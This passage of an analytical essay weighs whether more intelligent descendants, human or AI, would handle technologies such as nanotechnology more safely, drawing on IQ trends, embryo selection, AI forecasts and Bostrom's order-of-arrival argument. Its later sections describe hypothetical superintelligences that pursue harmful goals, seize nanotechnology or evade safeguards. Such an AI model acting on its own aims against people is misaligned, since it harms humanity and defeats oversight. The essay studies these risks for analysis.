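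The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The machine did nearly all the discovering, but people still decided what to do with the result. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in late July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, PostQuantum.com later reported. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's messages at risk.

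People had more trouble checking a second result, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found the method in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. An outside commentary, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), judged the two results very different in quality, so one success is a poor reason to skip checking the next one.

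Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck as models produce more research. The obvious remedy is to let models do the checking, and Mythos had already written software to verify its own attack on HAWK. Relying on that software was fairly safe because the attack runs from start to finish, and anyone can see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack would take far too much computing to run, so people have to follow the reasoning themselves or trust whoever did.

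War gives people much less time to check. The United States used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *Newsweek* reported in November that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*.

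Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have shared the work, and they may have prepared some targets long before, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on each. A human makes the final decision whether an officer studies the evidence for an hour or approves a list that a machine drew up, but in the second case people have little real control. The public evidence doesn't yet show which is closer to what happened at Minab.

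## How fast each lineage is gaining intelligence

The everyday claim assumes that whoever ends up making the decisions, people or machines, will be more intelligent than people are now. In this section, "descendant" means a later member of either lineage, including future AI systems and people born in the future, whether or not anyone has selected or edited their genes. The evidence about people comes mostly from IQ tests, which compare people with one another. By convention, the average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, so about two people in three score between 85 and 115.

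### A century of test scores

Through most of the twentieth century, each generation did better on IQ tests than the one before. James Flynn documented this trend, now called the Flynn effect, in the 1980s, so psychologists already had a sign of rising intelligence when Minsky wrote in 1994 that there was "no sign that we're getting smarter". *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three points a decade.

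Over a century that comes to 30 points, which is hard to take literally. The average person of 1900 would then score about 70 by the standards of 2000, low enough for a psychologist to suspect an intellectual disability. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats other researchers' warning that younger people's higher scores don't show that they are smarter in practice.

The rise has also stopped or reversed in some places. According to the Danish study, one review found falling scores in seven European countries, and a later synthesis found them in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas.

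Some researchers feared that the cause was genetic. On this theory, less able parents had long been having more children than others, and improvements in schools, food and health care had hidden the damage until those improvements stopped. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested the theory in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using the scores of Norwegian conscripts born from 1962 to 1991. The average score rose through the 1975 birth year and then fell.

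The researchers compared full brothers, who get their genes from the same two parents. Being born in 1985 rather than 1980 doesn't give a boy worse genes than his brother. A genetic decline would therefore appear between families but not within them.

In a simple comparison, scores also rose and fell within families, but they fell much less than they did between families, which left some room for the genetic theory. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg 2019) explains that the economists then adjusted for possible changes in the effects of birth order and for the tendency of very high scorers' brothers to score closer to the average. They also found that more and more men had no score on record and that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages had hidden part of the decline. After the adjustments, the trends within and between families matched. Less able men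 also had fewer children in these data, not more.

This is strong evidence that something in the environment caused both the rise and the fall, but it doesn't show what. It is also unclear whether intelligence changed at all. The Norwegian test has separate parts on figure patterns, word meanings and arithmetic. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise until 1993 came mainly from the figures part, and the later fall mainly from the other two. If general ability had changed, all three should have moved together. They conclude that the scores reflect particular skills and changes in how the test works.

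Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, note that the arithmetic section of the test became multiple-choice in the 1990s, around the time scores began to fall. A new format can change scores without any change in ability, but this one can't explain why men also did worse on the word section.

The twentieth century gives little support to the idea that people naturally become more intelligent. Another 24 years of the old trend would raise average IQ scores by about seven points by 2050, and an equal decline would lower them by the same amount. AI may also raise or lower human intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which 58% of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among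 the public, 37% expected this and 39% expected people to get worse.

### Genes linked to education

The Norwegian result is consistent with natural selection still acting on human minds. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, measured this selection in Iceland, where genealogical records are nearly complete. They gave each person a polygenic score for length of education, which adds up many DNA variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with length of education in earlier studies. The score explained 3.7% of the variation in length of education among Icelanders.

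People with higher scores had slightly fewer children. For each standard deviation higher in score, women had 0.084 fewer and men 0.054 fewer. Most of the difference came from people with higher scores having their first child later. A woman's score does not correlate with how many children she has at age 22 or older.

The selection term of the Price equation converts these figures into a rate of change. For mothers, it is −0.084 divided by their average of 2.84 children, then halved because a mother supplies half of a child's genes, which gives −0.015 standard deviations a generation. Fathers add another −0.010. After accounting for the length of a generation and for high scorers having children later, Kong and colleagues estimated a fall of about 0.010 standard deviations a decade.

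They also checked the scores directly. This was difficult because high scorers live longer, so the old people who lived to give a sample had unusually high scores for their generation. Among people born from 1940 onwards, for whom this bias is smaller, the score fell by 0.012 a decade, which agrees well with the result from the other method.

The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast. Even then, the effect on intelligence would be small. On the very generous assumption that one standard deviation of the full component corresponds to one standard deviation of IQ, a fall of 0.03 standard deviations a decade would lower IQ by less than half a point in that time. That is fast for evolution, but at that rate it would take more than 60 years to lose the three points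 that scores gained each decade during the Flynn effect.

Later studies found a similar pattern in Britain and a more mixed one elsewhere. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, found that among 409,629 Britons, genetic scores predicting more education, higher earnings and better health also predicted fewer children. Among older parents, the same scores predicted more children. Like several Nordic studies, *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites Swedish records in which men who scored higher on conscription tests had more children.

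This selection depends so much on country, sex and age at parenthood that it could easily change direction within a few generations. Kari Stefansson, one of the Icelandic researchers, says in the Progress Educational Trust's *Education genes linked to lower fertility are declining* that better schooling may also keep the genetic decline from having much effect on how educated people are.

### Choosing among embryos

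Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already have several embryos tested and choose one by its polygenic score. A standard approximation for the average gain in IQ, compared with choosing at random, is:

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

- n is the number of embryos.
- i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 10 embryos it is about 1.54.
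- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.
- R² is the share of the differences in IQ that the score explains.
- The 2 is there because full siblings vary less than strangers do. The variance of the score among one couple's embryos is about half that in the whole population.

With 10 embryos and an R² of 10%, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

The R² should come from comparing siblings, since all the embryos would grow up with the same parents. Among unrelated people, a score can pick up the effects of a good home as well as those of genes. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap between predictions for siblings and for unrelated people to estimate how much of the latter comes from differences between families. It reports a best R² of 11% for cognitive abilities among unrelated people, which would give 5.4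 points if none of it came from such differences.

A newer score does better. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports that the score explains 16.4% of the differences in fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, among unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. With that figure, the formula gives a gain of 6.6 points. This is an upper limit, because the score's effect may be weaker within families. If it were a fifth weaker, the gain would be 5.3 points.

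*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on two groups of siblings and reports evidence that its genetic effects are direct, so they don't merely reflect family circumstances. But the developers kept the algorithm secret, so outsiders can't easily check how well it predicts.

| Embryos | R² = 10% | R² = 11% | R² = 16.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
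| 5 | 3.9 points | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 5.4 points | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 8.8 points | 10.8 points |

The gain from each extra embryo shrinks quickly, as the bottom row shows, and few couples could produce close to 100. The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, which often doesn't happen. If the best of 10 fails and the parents use the second-best, the gain at 16.4% drops from 6.6 points to about 4.3. Parents may also care more about avoiding a serious disease than about IQ, and the embryo with the best score for disease risk probably won't have the best score for IQ.

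A gain of 6.6 points would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 67th percentile. That might matter a good deal to the child, but if one birth in a hundred involved such selection, humanity's average would rise by only 0.07 points.

### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle create genetic combinations that no couple would produce by chance, while selection is limited to those that two parents happen to produce. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu, who advised the Chinese genomics company BGI, estimates that improving every relevant variant at once could raise intelligence by "about 100 standard deviations", to an IQ of over 1,000.

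Coin tosses show where a number like this can come from. Suppose 5,000 places in the genome affect intelligence equally, and each of a person's two copies has an even chance of being the good version. A person's genes are then like 10,000 tosses, with heads standing for the good version. The average is 5,000 heads and the standard deviation is 50, so all heads is 5,000, or 100 standard deviations, above the average. People are bunched near the middle, and nobody gets close to 10,000 heads.

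The arithmetic is sound, but it needs several assumptions:

- Geneticists know which variants cause higher intelligence, as opposed to merely sitting near the ones that do.
- Thousands of edits to one embryo do no harm.
- The effects keep adding up far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

The last is the most doubtful. Variants that help in an ordinary brain might do nothing, or cause disease, when combined with thousands of others. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because IQ ranks people against a population, and there would be no one with similar ability to compare against.

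Far fewer edits would still be useful if they worked. In the coin model, each change from tails to heads adds at most 15/50, or 0.3 points, so matching the 6.6 points from choosing among 10 embryos would take at least 22 correct edits.

The first known gene-edited babies were twins whose birth the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018. He had targeted only one gene, CCR5, in the hope of protecting them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Editing can leave some of an embryo's cells unchanged or alter DNA in the wrong place, and every extra edit adds another chance of a mistake. Hsu expected people to have begun using embryo editing to engineer intelligence by 2050. Even if that is right, the first children edited this way would be in school until the 2060s.

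### AI systems

AI systems don't have to grow up, and a new model can replace an old one within months. The research group Epoch AI tracks their progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, because a single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. As Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI system together, much as an examiner might compare students who had taken different but overlapping exams.

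| Released | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on 9 November, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored nearly 12 points more than Fable 5 had five months earlier, whereas the trend predicted a gain of about 6. Epoch had changed its scoring method in between, but this moved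 strong models' scores by only about one point on average. AI's growing part in AI research might explain some of the jump, though Bogaart and colleagues point out that the jump is only one data point.

These points can't be compared with IQ points. An IQ score describes a person's place among other people, while Epoch fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and could have chosen 13 and 15 instead. The two scales are easy to confuse because 130 and 150 would also be high IQs. Dividing AI's 14 points a year by the Flynn effect's 0.3 points a year therefore doesn't show that machines are improving 47 times as fast as people.

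The points are easier to interpret when converted into the length of tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of this horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, so the software tasks models can complete become about seven times as long each year.

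Software is a favourable case because a program can often check immediately whether the code works. On messier work, models do worse than their scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that better measurement is becoming both harder and more necessary.

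Still, the direction of change is clearer for AI systems than for people. The best AI systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, and no test of unmodified people shows a similar gain over three or even thirty years.

### A child born in 2028

The two lineages also develop on different timescales. In April and May 2026, in the survey mentioned above, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that an AI system exists that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must be commercially available, do better than the professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much.

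The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, when a child born in 2028 will be 22.

| Forecast, assuming it happens this century | Year | Age of a child born in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 25% date | 2039 | 11 |
| Superforecasters' median | 2047 | 19 |
| Experts' median | 2050 | 22 |
| Experts' 75% date | 2065 | 37 |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events. The experts' answer is conditional on an "if", so it has to be multiplied by the 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers together imply about a 40% chance that AI will be able to outdo the best professionals at all desk work by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% around 2057. On that reading, the child born in 2028 has slightly better than even odds of starting a career before that happens.

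Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. Hsu's essay cites a poll published in 2014 in which machine intelligence experts also expected human-level AI around 2050, with superhuman AI less than 30 years later. Setting aside differences in definition, the expected wait has shrunk from 36 years to 24 only because time has passed.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that nearly all of the panel's early forecasts were far more modest than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was close. The experts were probably too cautious on one short-range question. In the 2026 survey, they expected the longest software task that AI could do with 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

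This is a reason to take the earlier dates in the table seriously. It doesn't show that 2050 is too late, because programming is one of the things AI does best, and the question about professionals covers every desk job. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from a group that models AI progress in detail, moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. It includes a forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it.

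Suppose parents in 2028 choose the best of 10 embryos and everything goes as well as the formula allows. In 2050 their child will be 22 and will score about seven points higher than a randomly chosen sibling would have. People seldom run a laboratory or a regulatory agency that young. If this person runs one at 45, that will be in 2073, eight years after the experts' 75% date.

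## Nanotechnology: whether it is safer for greater intelligence to come first

A regulator in 2073 might have to deal with molecular nanotechnology, and an AI system might have to do so much sooner. In this section, "descendant" means any later person or AI system that is more intelligent than people are now and might control the technology. If greater intelligence would lead descendants to handle nanotechnology more safely, people today have a reason to want them to arrive before it does. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued for that order, with superintelligence as the descendant.

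### The feared harms

The worst fear is deliberate misuse. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, warned that mature nanotechnology would let someone build machines the size of bacteria that feed on organic matter, copy themselves and destroy the biosphere. Unlike nuclear weapons, these machines would need no rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could look for. Bostrom also thought they would be considerably easier to develop than a defence, so he expected a period in which the weapon exists and the defence doesn't. He also cited an argument that a nanotechnology arms race between states would be less stable than a nuclear one, because each side would have strong reasons to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

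Less exotic weapons might become a problem sooner. GiveWell's 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, describes desktop factories that could turn common materials into anything modern industry makes, including more factories. A small group that owned such a factory could make many weapons cheaply.

K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the idea of runaway self-copying machines ("grey goo") famous, told GiveWell that they couldn't arise by accident because somebody would have to design them on purpose. Bostrom worried more about malice than accidents, though he noted that armies sometimes accept risks a careful engineer would refuse.

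Nanotechnology might also make the world safer. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, Ben Snodin (2022) points out that states might replace nuclear and biological weapons with new ones that are more useful to them and less likely to end civilisation. Snodin is unsure whether nanotechnology would be good or bad on balance.

### Where the technology stands in 2026

Chemists already make molecular machines, which are molecules with parts that move to do a job. An assembler would guide chemical reactions to build something. A manufacturing system would coordinate many such devices, and a self-replicating system would make working copies of itself. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, stresses that having one of these doesn't mean having the others. A computer-chip factory, for instance, can't make another chip factory. The grey goo scenario needs a self-replicating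 system, and nobody is close to building one.

The work most like Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a fine needle over a surface and detects atoms by a tiny electric current. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversed version, in which a flat silicon chip moves above molecules standing upright on a surface, and each molecule serves as both needle and tool.

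Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this microscope to build with carbon, two atoms at a time:

1. Strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a spot where carbon can bond.
2. Remove the iodine atom that caps the tool molecule, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
3. Bring the chip and the molecule together until a bond forms.
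4. Pull them apart, so that the carbon pair breaks off the molecule and stays on the chip.

Their largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms. In a smaller structure that took four transfers, the success rate for each step was between 84% and 97%, which gives about a 70% chance of all four succeeding in a row. The company can also remove atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) redesigned the tool molecule, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and then removed silicon from the chip in all 163 attempts. They made structures by removing about ten atoms one after another.

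This is impressive control over matter, but it is a long way from a factory. The carbon work took place in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Even with a 97% success rate per step, 100 steps in a row would all succeed only about 5% of the time, so builders will have to find and fix mistakes as they go. Blue and colleagues have a first, simple way to do this by picking up stray silicon atoms.

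Speed is a bigger problem. An AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States spent 25 hours arranging 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Each move took about a minute, and a person occasionally had to repair the needle. Drexler's designs call for each device to perform over a million operations a second, which is more than 60 million times as fast, and for production equipment that can double itself in less than three hours. At that speed, Minsky's 30 doublings would take three and a half days instead of 30 weeks.

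Drexler prefers to start with biological molecules. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he says that AI has removed an obstacle that held up protein design for 40 years, but that the chain of further developments "remains long". DNA origami, the folding of DNA into chosen shapes, has also advanced, but Dam (2026) reports in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* that problems with stability, scale and manufacturing still limit its use.

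Scientists don't agree that the full technology is possible. According to GiveWell, a review by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but wouldn't rely on them to predict what future factories could do. Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible at between 20% and 70%. If it is feasible, his median date for its arrival was 2110. He gave it a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without "transformative" AI coming first, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Snodin warns that these guesses are very unstable. But they suggest that AI will probably come first even if nobody tries to make that happen, since the experts surveyed in 2026 had a median date of 2050 for AI that outdoes most professionals at desk work.

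### The order-of-arrival argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks either way. If it turns out well, superintelligence could protect them from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not similarly protect them from superintelligence. So people who get superintelligence first may face only one of the two risks, while people who get nanotechnology first have to survive both.

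Some invented numbers make the argument clearer. Let n be the probability that nanotechnology, if it comes first, causes an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's value. Let s be the same probability for superintelligence. If n = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the total risks are:

- Nanotechnology first: 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44
- Superintelligence first: 0.30

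Extra time could reverse this result. If nanotechnology came first and superintelligence much later, researchers would have longer to work on alignment, and s might fall to a lower value, s′. Developing nanotechnology first would then be safer if 1 − 0.8 × (1 − s′) is less than 0.30, which requires s′ to be below 0.125. In general, s′ must be below (s − n)/(1 − n). The table keeps s at 0.3 and varies n.

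| Nanotechnology risk (n) | Total risk, nanotechnology first, with s unchanged | Value that s′ must be below to reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.314 | 0.286 |
| 0.05 | 0.335 | 0.263 |
| 0.10 | 0.370 | 0.222 |
| 0.20 | 0.440 | 0.125 |
| 0.30 | 0.510 | 0 (impossible) |

A little progress on alignment makes waiting worthwhile if nanotechnology is only slightly dangerous, but no amount is enough if nanotechnology is at least as dangerous as superintelligence. This may help explain Bostrom's conclusion, because in 2002 he had ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of extinction, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, though he offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. The top rows of the table are the relevant ones for anyone who now thinks AI is much more dangerous than nanotechnology.

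The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- Somebody will build superintelligence eventually.
- A superintelligence that doesn't cause a catastrophe is aligned, and it can stop everyone else from misusing nanotechnology.
- The two risks are independent.
- Trying to get superintelligence first doesn't make it more dangerous.

The first assumption matters because nanotechnology alone carries a risk of 0.2, which is less than 0.3. With the original numbers, developing nanotechnology first is safer if the chance that anyone later builds superintelligence is below about 42%. Few people who follow AI in 2026 would put that chance so low, but a lasting international ban could change their minds.

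The second assumption is more doubtful. In 2002 Bostrom had explained that superintelligence might offer protection by speeding up all of nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous machines and adequate defences. If this period would normally last 11 years, with a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, the nanotechnology risk would be about 0.2. If a superintelligence cut the period to one year, that risk would fall to 0.02, and the total risk with superintelligence first would be 0.314.

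The physicist Michael Nielsen objects in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that this is "not obvious at all", because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. If better tools for attackers raised the risk in that single year to 30%, the total would be 0.51, which is worse than meeting nanotechnology first. A single superintelligence loyal to everybody would presumably refuse to help attackers. The objection is stronger if there are several superintelligences, each obeying a different government or company.

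But a single superintelligence that could stop any misuse anywhere would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, and the people it protected from nanotechnology would depend completely on its staying good.

The third assumption matters less. The risks probably aren't independent, since a civilisation that handles one technology carelessly is likely to mishandle the other. Suppose there is an even chance that ours is a careful civilisation, with n = 0 and s = 0.1, or a careless one, with n = 0.4 and s = 0.5. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.3. With nanotechnology first, the chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60. The total risk falls from 0.44 to 0.40, because a civilisation that survives nanotechnology is more likely to be a careful one. But superintelligence first still has a risk of 0.30, and this kind of correlation can never make nanotechnology first the safer order,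 because in both civilisations facing two risks is at least as dangerous as facing one of them. Nanotechnology first could be safer only if it made superintelligence less dangerous, for example by frightening governments into cooperating.

Developing nanotechnology first could equally make superintelligence more dangerous. Snodin thinks nanotechnology might lead to cheaper and more powerful computers, which would bring advanced AI sooner. In that case, that order wouldn't give researchers extra time. If developing nanotechnology first raised s to 0.4, the total risk would be 0.52.

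Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Great care takes time, so the two parts of this advice conflict. If a rush to be first raised s from 0.30 to 0.44, it would cancel the whole advantage of the better order.

On Snodin's guesses, nanotechnology gives little reason to rush to superintelligence. If people put off superintelligence until 2040, there would be roughly a 2% chance that nanotechnology arrived first. If its arrival carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting would add a risk of about 0.004, and would be worthwhile if it lowered s from 0.300 to below 0.297. Snodin's estimate of that 2% chance may be far too low, since AI is already speeding up the design of molecules. But even if the chance were ten times as high, s would only have to fall below 0.27. Bostrom took up the timing of superintelligence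 again in 2026, but the case for hurrying now would need a stronger reason than nanotechnology.

### Whether more intelligent means safer

Bostrom's order makes sense only if the superintelligence has the right aims, so it doesn't support the simpler idea that more intelligent descendants will be safer. Intelligence helps most with knowing what a dangerous technology can do. Handling the technology well also takes aims that include not hurting people, and enough coordination to stop others from misusing it.

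Even there, greater intelligence helps attackers as well as defenders, since someone who understands self-copying machines well enough to design a defence can probably also design a better weapon. HAWK's designers could withdraw it once Claude had found a way to attack it, but there is no such option if someone finds a way to attack the biosphere.

Greater intelligence would also bring new hazards sooner. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to develop every technology that people can now foresee, along with many "of which we are as yet clueless". Some of those could be dangerous in ways that nobody has prepared for. Capable people already create hazards by accident. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice and produced a mousepox virus that killed all the infected animals and about half of the vaccinated ones.

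A superintelligence could still have harmful aims. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning the solar system into a giant calculator. In another, its only goal is to make paperclips. Both machines would understand that people object, but their goals would give them no reason to care. Bostrom also counts it as a failure if a superintelligence faithfully serves a small group that wants to rule everyone else.

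A hostile superintelligence could itself use nanotechnology. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence would probably develop molecular manufacturing soon after it arrived, along with weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. So "superintelligence first" means that nanotechnology follows shortly afterwards, controlled by a machine instead of people. s has to include everything a badly designed superintelligence might do with nanotechnology.

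Bostrom argued that a superintelligence whose top goal is to be friendly wouldn't choose to become unfriendly, because that would make its goal harder to achieve. This argument applies only to a mind with a clear top goal, which is the kind Bostrom recommended building. Today's AI systems get their values from training instead, and those values don't always carry over to unfamiliar situations.

Coordination can fail even when everybody is clever and nobody wants a catastrophe. Suppose two rival states have weapons that greatly favor striking first. A state that strikes first has a 10% chance of being destroyed, and a state that waits and is attacked has a 90% chance. If p is the probability that the other side is about to attack, waiting carries a 0.9p risk of destruction, so striking is safer whenever p is above about 11%. If nanotechnology made surprise attacks more decisive, changing those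 chances to 1% and 99%, striking would be safer whenever p was above about 1%. Cleverer generals would estimate p more accurately, but they would have the same incentive to strike first, and each would know that the other had it too.

Many intelligent people took part in the nuclear arms race. John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and computer science, was a key architect of American nuclear strategy. Bostrom repeats a report that von Neumann thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. If one of the cleverest people of the century really believed this, he had not found a way to prevent it. Such a war has been avoided so far partly because of more ordinary things, such as treaties, telephone lines between leaders and a good deal of luck.

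More intelligent descendants might be better at making treaties and checking that others keep them, but also better at cheating. Which effect is larger depends on what they want and how much they trust each other, which intelligence tests don't measure.

### Defences, safeguards and bans

If intelligence isn't enough, the order of other inventions may matter more. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For nanotechnology, people would put defences in place before many states or groups could build nanotechnology weapons. People could follow this plan without becoming more intelligent, but they would need to know which inventions are defensive.

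Nielsen doubts that people can know in advance which technologies are defensive. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to attack because it has less to fear from retaliation. Even vaccines can help an aggressor who has them and denies them to others. Bostrom's list of protective technologies included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and superintelligence, which few people today would call defensive. Nielsen suspects that opinion about superintelligence changed partly because the public worry around 2002 was about nanotechnology, and now it is about AI.

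Despite these examples, Nielsen accepts that it is often clear whether an existing technology reduces risk, as with flame-retardant building materials. It is much harder to tell for a technology nobody has built, such as a worldwide immune system against self-copying machines. A network of devices that could find and destroy other people's machines anywhere on Earth might itself be a formidable weapon. Nielsen therefore wants independent people to keep re-examining which projects count as protective. He also finds it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for defence, which he calls unsettling.

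Decentralised safeguards would concentrate less power in one place. Engineers could avoid self-copying, make machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any copying error stops them working. Drexler suggested to GiveWell that factories could be built to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. Each manufacturer can adopt such measures without waiting for a world government or a superintelligence. The measures should work well against accidents, but they would do much less against someone who deliberately builds an unrestricted factory, which is the danger that worried Bostrom most.

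Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up nanotechnology. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay for *Wired*, he argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were uniquely dangerous because their products might copy themselves, and that people should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This is the only proposal here that could avoid both risks in the order-of-arrival argument, if people gave up both nanotechnology and superintelligence for good.

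Bostrom replied in 2002 that no ban on a profitable technology is likely to prevent every violation. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but a single violation involving self-copying machines could be fatal. Nielsen thinks this dismisses bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any formal ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

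A partial ban that halved n from 0.2 to 0.1 would also reduce the calculated total risk with nanotechnology first from 0.44 to 0.37. Research that needs special microscopes and temperatures near absolute zero is fairly easy to monitor, so a ban would be easier to enforce now than after somebody had built a desktop factory. But governments would be banning a technology that may never work, and they would lose possible benefits in medicine and clean energy. GiveWell's interviewees thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss the approach of dangerous capabilities. That favours watching the field for now and keeping stricter measures ready.

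The futurist Ray Kurzweil rejected Joy's broad version of relinquishment in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), partly because it would drive research underground, where less responsible people would continue it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild. He thought people could defend themselves against hostile nanotechnology with protective nanotechnology, and eventually with advanced AI. He considered hostile AI the harder threat because, he argued, a greater intelligence can always get around safeguards designed by a lesser one.

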